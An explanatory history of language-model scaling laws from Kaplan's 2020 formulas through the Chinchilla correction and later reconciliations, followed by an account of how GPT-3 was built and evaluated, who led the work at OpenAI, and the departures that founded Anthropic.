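The parameter law applies to a model that has ample text and trains until it stops improving. The data law applies to a large model with limited text, whose training stops once the loss on held-out text no longer falls. The compute law assumes the best split of the budget between model size and training. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents set the rate of improvement and are all small, so each further gain requires a much larger increase in scale. But the team saw no sign of the trends levelling off, even though the models spanned six orders of magnitude in size.

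A further formula combines the first two laws:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are the large constants in the table, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. The formula reduces to the parameter law when text is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the data law when model size is unlimited. When both are limited, a shortage of text reduces the benefit of a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a performance penalty.

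The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, departed clearly from the trend. By the parameter law, though, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters, so shape is unimportant only in comparison with the enormous range of model sizes in the study. The basic design still mattered, since LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use.

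### A price for a larger model

Suppose a laboratory has a 1.5-billion-parameter model and is considering one with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many. Since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, the parameter law predicts that the loss would fall by about 30%, from about 2.30 to 1.60, if data is not a bottleneck. Perplexity would fall from about 10 to 5.

The cost follows from a simple count. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so

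C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times as large and train on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as much data.

The team favoured size so heavily because large models learned more from each token. The most efficient plan was to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. The team estimated that, compared with the usual practice of training almost to the end, this would take 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss. The number of steps hardly grew with the compute budget, because most of the extra text could go into bigger batches. Many processors can work on one batch at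 once, so a laboratory could get a better model by buying more hardware, without training for much longer.

These formulas made the gains from a much larger model look predictable. A thousand times the compute would reduce the loss to about 0.71 times its previous value. If the original model had 1.5 billion parameters and was the best size for its compute, the larger one would have about 230 billion and train on 6.5 times the data. The size didn't have to be exact, since a model from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needed only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

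The team acknowledged that their formulas predicted loss, and that nobody had shown how a given drop in loss would translate into useful abilities. The formulas also contradicted each other at very large scale. Data grew so slowly under the compute-efficient plan that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what the data law allowed. The team estimated that this would happen near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of about ten, and expected the laws to fail at that point or sooner. Even so, they suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

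### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways. They compared the lowest points of many training curves, varied model size at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula to all the results. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against 0.73 in 2020. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute.

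For the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, the 2020 formula gives a best size of several hundred billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion. They tested the upper estimate by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as Gopher. The table includes scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

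| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla also beat Gopher on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. The comparison is good, though not perfect, because the two models had almost the same design and were trained on text from the same collection. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, however, and DeepMind had only these two runs at full scale. The comparison with GPT-3 is looser because GPT-3 was trained on different text.

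Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows where the loss comes from:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little data. With DeepMind's fitted constants and GPT-3's size and data, the parameter term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.22. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and refitted the formula, and their constants give 0.06 and 0.13. Both sets of constants are based on models trained on DeepMind's text, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-3, but both indicate that more data would have helped it much more than more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model should train on at least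 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what GPT-3 had.

### Why the 2020 estimate was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters and is usually lowered gradually during training. The OpenAI team had used the same long schedule for lowering it with every model, so runs judged partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rate. This made short runs look worse than they needed to. Two studies in 2024 found that this explanation, though plausible, accounted for little of the gap.

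*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to the embedding parameters, which OpenAI had left out of its count. Embeddings make up most of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million other parameters has about 5.7 million in all, and one with 100 million has about 122 million. The count without embeddings grows 100-fold while the full count grows only 21-fold, so the best model size seems to rise faster than it does. When Pearce and Song left the embeddings out of DeepMind's formula and restricted it to the sizes OpenAI had studied, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when counting every parameter and 0.74 when leaving the embeddings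 out.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the OpenAI study with models of up to 901 million parameters and corrected its method in stages. The table shows the exponent for model size on two collections of web text.

| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the final layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
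| Also with a shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also with a learning-rate decay suited to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| With tuned batch size and optimiser settings, and no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting figures are above 0.73 because OpenAI's raw measurement was 0.88, which the team had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer's compute out of its count, along with the embeddings, so the two 2024 studies agree on this point. The warmup mattered because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and the smallest models should have stopped training before it ended. They had to use more text than they needed, which exaggerated the best amount of data at small compute budgets and made that amount seem to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

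Porian and colleagues' experiments used roughly a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's and therefore give a better estimate of how much each cause contributed. All the causes they found have less effect as models grow, so OpenAI's error came largely from extrapolating from small models. OpenAI's team had partly anticipated the problem, listing among the paper's caveats that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. According to Porian and colleagues, the estimate had already influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models by the time anyone corrected it.

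### What has lasted

Predicting loss from scale has held up better than the 2020 rule for allocating compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also found smooth trends across their models, used the same estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and agreed that the most efficient training stops well before a model has finished improving. They added a constant, E, that sets a lower limit on loss. The 2020 laws lack this constant and so imply that loss could fall to zero, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that it could not.

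Around 20 tokens per parameter is still the usual rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it that way, but *EfficientLLM* (2025) cautions that the ratio may vary. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the need to balance model size against data as the lasting result, and says the exponents depend on the models and methods used to estimate them.

Developers now often deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run, which matters when many people use it. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned running costs as a reason to choose a smaller model, but only in an appendix.

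Their combined formula has had mixed results. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted it to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used it to predict runs with other ratios. The formula explained 50% of the variation on average, compared with 78% for DeepMind's formula. But *Skaling* (2026) combined DeepMind's exponents with the 2020 formula's way of linking size and data, and the hybrid mostly predicted better than DeepMind's formula. On one set of runs, the hybrid's error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of that of DeepMind's formula.

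Researchers have not settled why loss follows power laws. Kaplan and colleagues called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and Zhao (2026) still cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining why.

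## GPT-3 and the roles of Dario Amodei and Tom Brown

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI built and tested the model and lists what each of the paper's 31 authors did. The list ends with "Dario Amodei designed and led the research."

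### The contribution statement

The GPT-3 paper's contribution statement is more explicit than anything OpenAI published about GPT-1 or GPT-2. It uses the word "led" for only three people: Clark for the analysis of ethical impacts, McCandlish for the analysis of scaling, and Amodei for the research as a whole. Amodei also helped implement the large models, run the pretraining experiments, build the tests and write the paper, so he did more than manage. As one of the writers, he may have helped describe his own role, but 30 co-authors, including Sutskever, put their names to the same text.

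Tom Brown is first in the author list, but he shares first authorship equally with Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. He is also credited first for the two central engineering jobs, which were building the models and the infrastructure to train them, and running the pretraining experiments. Brown was the lead author of GPT-3 in the sense that he was the first of four equal authors and central to the engineering, but the description is misleading if it suggests that he directed the project. In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020) called himself "one of many authors" and credited almost all of OpenAI.

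Several people from the earlier projects had smaller but important parts:

- Kaplan and McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used the scaling laws to guide the choice of model size and data.
- Radford had originally shown that few-shot learning occurs in language models. He also prepared the training data with Mann and advised on tests.
- Wu, Radford's equal on the GPT-2 paper, helped implement the large models.
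- Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up such models and advised five of the authors.
- David Luan, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, is not an author of this one, but the team thanked him for "initial support in scaling up this project".

Sutskever is last in the author list and Amodei second to last. Without the statement, a reader following the usual conventions would have assumed Sutskever was the senior researcher on GPT-3.

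### Building the model

The team kept GPT-2's design but, to save computation, let each position in alternate layers draw only on a band of nearby tokens instead of on everything before it. The team also doubled the context window to 2,048 tokens. It trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text.

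The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Each layer has about 12 × 12,288² weights, or 1.81 billion, with a third in attention and the rest in the feed-forward network. The 96 layers together have 173.9 billion weights. The embeddings bring the total to 174.6 billion, which the team rounded to 175 billion.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team trained a classifier to tell curated text, such as WebText, from raw Common Crawl, and kept mainly the pages that scored well. Filtering the pages and removing near-duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Training drew more heavily on the sources the team trusted most.

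| Source | Passes through the source | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

Training thus used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl but went through Wikipedia more than three times. The figures for WebText2 are slightly inconsistent, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes.

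The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the cost of training:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaflop/s-days of compute, calculated from the rounded parameter count. Brown and colleagues used the unrounded count and give 3,640. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is close to GPT-2 in size, took 27.5 petaflop/s-days.

GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The team used Nvidia's V100 graphics processors, which had at most 32 gigabytes of memory each, so no single processor could hold the model. The engineers placed different layers on different processors and split the large matrix multiplications within each layer among several processors. They trained the model on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

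Brown gave more detail in an August 2025 interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. According to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a summary of that interview, OpenAI first hired him for engineering tasks such as building an environment for the video game StarCraft, and he later played a large part in moving the GPT-3 work from TPUs, Google's AI chips, to graphics processors. The summary is machine-written, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the hardware and credits listed in the GPT-3 paper.

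In the 2020 talk, Brown said GPT-3's main innovation was "just making the model very, very big", which made it costly to train and run and dependent on "a crazy distributed system". He also considered the architecture outdated. Because of T5, a Google model that came out while the team was working, he believed a better design would have improved GPT-3 considerably.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

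OpenAI had tested GPT-2 on tasks without training it on them. The GPT-3 team studied the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction. In the one-shot setting, it also gets one example, and in the few-shot setting it gets as many as fit in its context window, usually 10 to 100. The model's parameters don't change in any of these settings, so it doesn't retain what it picks up from the examples when the next prompt begins.

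The following prompt uses the team's format for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The first two lines are invented examples, and the third is the question.

> Maria filled the kettle because she wanted a cup of ____. → tea
>
> The sky turned black and it started to ____. → rain
>
> George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____. →

The model continues all this as a single text, ideally with "bat". Without the examples, nothing in the prompt shows that exactly one word is missing, so the model spreads its probability over longer continuations too. Examples in this format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. They lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, and even GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none.

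| Test | Best earlier system | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| CoQA | 90.7 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

The TriviaQA result is all the more impressive because the earlier system had been fine-tuned on the task and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone. On Natural Questions, which are real queries with answers in Wikipedia, GPT-3 fell well short, even of a fine-tuned T5 model that scored 36.6 without documents to consult. GPT-2 had scored only about 4% on the same test. The team suspected that these questions depend on very fine detail.

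GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU on French-to-English translation when given only an instruction and 39.2 when given 64 examples, up from GPT-2's 11.5. In GPT-3's training text, 7% was in languages other than English, so the model's larger size was not the only cause of the improvement.

GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two pieces of text. On ANLI, a set of entailment problems chosen to be hard for language models, the smaller models scored about 33%, the same as random guessing. GPT-3 reached 40.2% on the third round. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, about the same as chance. Brown and colleagues suggested that a model that processes text only from left to right may be badly suited to tasks that require looking back and comparing. In his talk a few months later, Brown said he didn't know the reason.

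The models' arithmetic improved abruptly with size. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones, while the 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Memorisation explains little of this, since the team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

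The team also returned to fake news, a worry from the GPT-2 dispute. Groups of about 80 Americans read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86% of the time about deliberately bad machine text and 52% of the time about GPT-3's text, which is barely better than guessing.

### Three predictions and a bug

Brown presented GPT-3 as a test of three predictions. The first two, implied by the scaling laws study, were that loss would keep falling as models grew and that larger models would learn more from their context. The third, suggested by GPT-2's results, was that lower loss would improve results on practical tasks. Before the experiment, Brown gave the first prediction about a 60% chance of holding at this scale. He said Kaplan and his fellow physicists had more faith in "the law of straight lines".

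The first prediction held, with loss following the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute and perhaps bending slightly at the end. The results also supported the second prediction, because the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts across 42 tests grew with model size. The third prediction held for most tasks, though ANLI and WiC were clear exceptions. Together these results partly answered an objection Kaplan's team had raised against its own work, that nobody had connected falling loss to useful abilities.

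A bug in preparing the training data complicates GPT-3's scores. The team had tried to delete any passage that shared a run of 13 words with a test, but the filter failed on long documents such as books. By the time the team discovered this, retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored GPT-3 on only the test items that had no overlap with the training text. In a quarter of the tests, more than half of the items had some overlap, but most scores hardly changed. The LAMBADA score fell from 86.4% to 86.0%.

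The team flagged its results on two tests as doubtful and dropped several other tests that appeared almost entirely in the training data. This was a reasonable fix, though the team acknowledged that the items without overlap may have been easier or harder than the rest.

### Who ran the language work

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. He was research director when GPT-2 appeared and became vice president of research in late 2019, while OpenAI was developing GPT-3. In both posts he oversaw the language models and the groups working on scaling laws and learning from human feedback. Those involved disagreed bitterly about who should control this work.

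Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal described the quarrel in a 2026 report, republished by To Vima, that drew on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. After Radford's early success, Brockman wanted to join the language project, and Dario Amodei wanted to keep him out. Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario gave Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman as one of his reasons. This mortified Radford, who felt that the executives were using him in their fight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman gave way.

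In a March 2020 review of Daniela Amodei's work, Brockman accused her of creating bureaucracy to get her way. Altman called the review "tough but fair", and she rebutted it point by point. Dario Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions. When Altman told the board of Dario's promotion in November 2019, he promised Dario the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and said Dario had agreed not to disparage other people's projects.

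In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao pairs Radford with Dario Amodei instead of Daniela. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an online essay whose writer admits that it is one-sided, includes long excerpts from the book. By Hao's account, Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. For GPT-2, Radford gathered the data while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. Amodei then argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible without immediately releasing the result, and wanted to use all 10,000 V100s in Microsoft's new supercomputer. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him, but many researchers doubted that the plan would work or preferred smaller steps.

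Hagey's and Hao's accounts are compatible if Daniela Amodei managed the team and her brother Dario set its direction from above. She is not an author of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 paper, which suggests her role was managerial. The GPT-3 paper also fits the story about Brockman, who appears only in the acknowledgements, among people who helped run evaluations. Both accounts rely heavily on the memories of people who had since become rivals, so they are better evidence of who held authority than of anyone's motives.

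### Later descriptions of Amodei's part

Short biographies of Amodei differ about his role in GPT-2 and GPT-3 more than the record justifies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* says he "led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3". The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* said he "helped develop" them. When Amodei left, OpenAI (2020) thanked him for "collaborating with the team" on both models and for setting the direction of research with Sutskever. The essay that quotes Hao goes further and says that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models, but it cites no evidence.

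Amodei led the research on GPT-3, though OpenAI described his role less strongly in its farewell to him than in the GPT-3 paper, published seven months earlier. For GPT-2, "led" describes his position as research director better than his part in the research itself, since Radford and Wu were the paper's first two authors.

An OpenAI press handout, also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describes some of the researchers' roles. It identifies Radford as the researcher "who developed DCGAN and GPT" and Kaplan as a research consultant. Brown works on scaling neural networks efficiently, and McCandlish leads a team that studies the science of scaling.

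The handout also contains the mistaken forecast that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling". It is unsigned, and the job descriptions date it to the second half of 2020. Amodei was still head of research then, but nothing shows that he wrote or approved the sentence, and it contradicts what he has said since. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he recalled that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, he and his allies believed more compute would keep improving models with "almost no end to this". He said this after events had proved him right, but the size of GPT-3 is good evidence that he held a similar view at the time.

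Scaling continued, and in 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that training costs were rising toward billions of dollars. OpenAI was right, however, that scaling would need to be combined with new ideas. Brown and colleagues had suggested learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images, and developers have since adopted all three.

### The API and the departures

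In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product, which let other companies' programs send prompts to the model and receive its replies. Mira Murati, who later became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, played a prominent part in the launch. OpenAI had eventually published every version of GPT-2, but it kept GPT-3's parameters private and sold access to the model.

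Hao reports that the launch persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, proposed combining separate efforts into one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources but did not get them.

By the end of 2020, a group had formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey's report in To Vima, Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. OpenAI announced his departure on 29 December in friendly terms, saying the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

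Amodei has since given safety as the reason. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the case for scaling, but his group did not think they took the resulting risks seriously enough. Hagey's reporting supports this account and also describes disputes over power and credit. Both explanations can be true, since people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders had reason to care about who controlled its strongest models.

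The new company was Anthropic. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, updated in May 2026, lists seven co-founders who left OpenAI in 2020: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Clark and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Mann also left, and some accounts call him a founder too. Dario Amodei became chief executive, and Brown is now chief compute officer, according to *Tom Brown*, a profile on an interview site. Radford stayed at OpenAI until late 2024. Sutskever left the same year and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.
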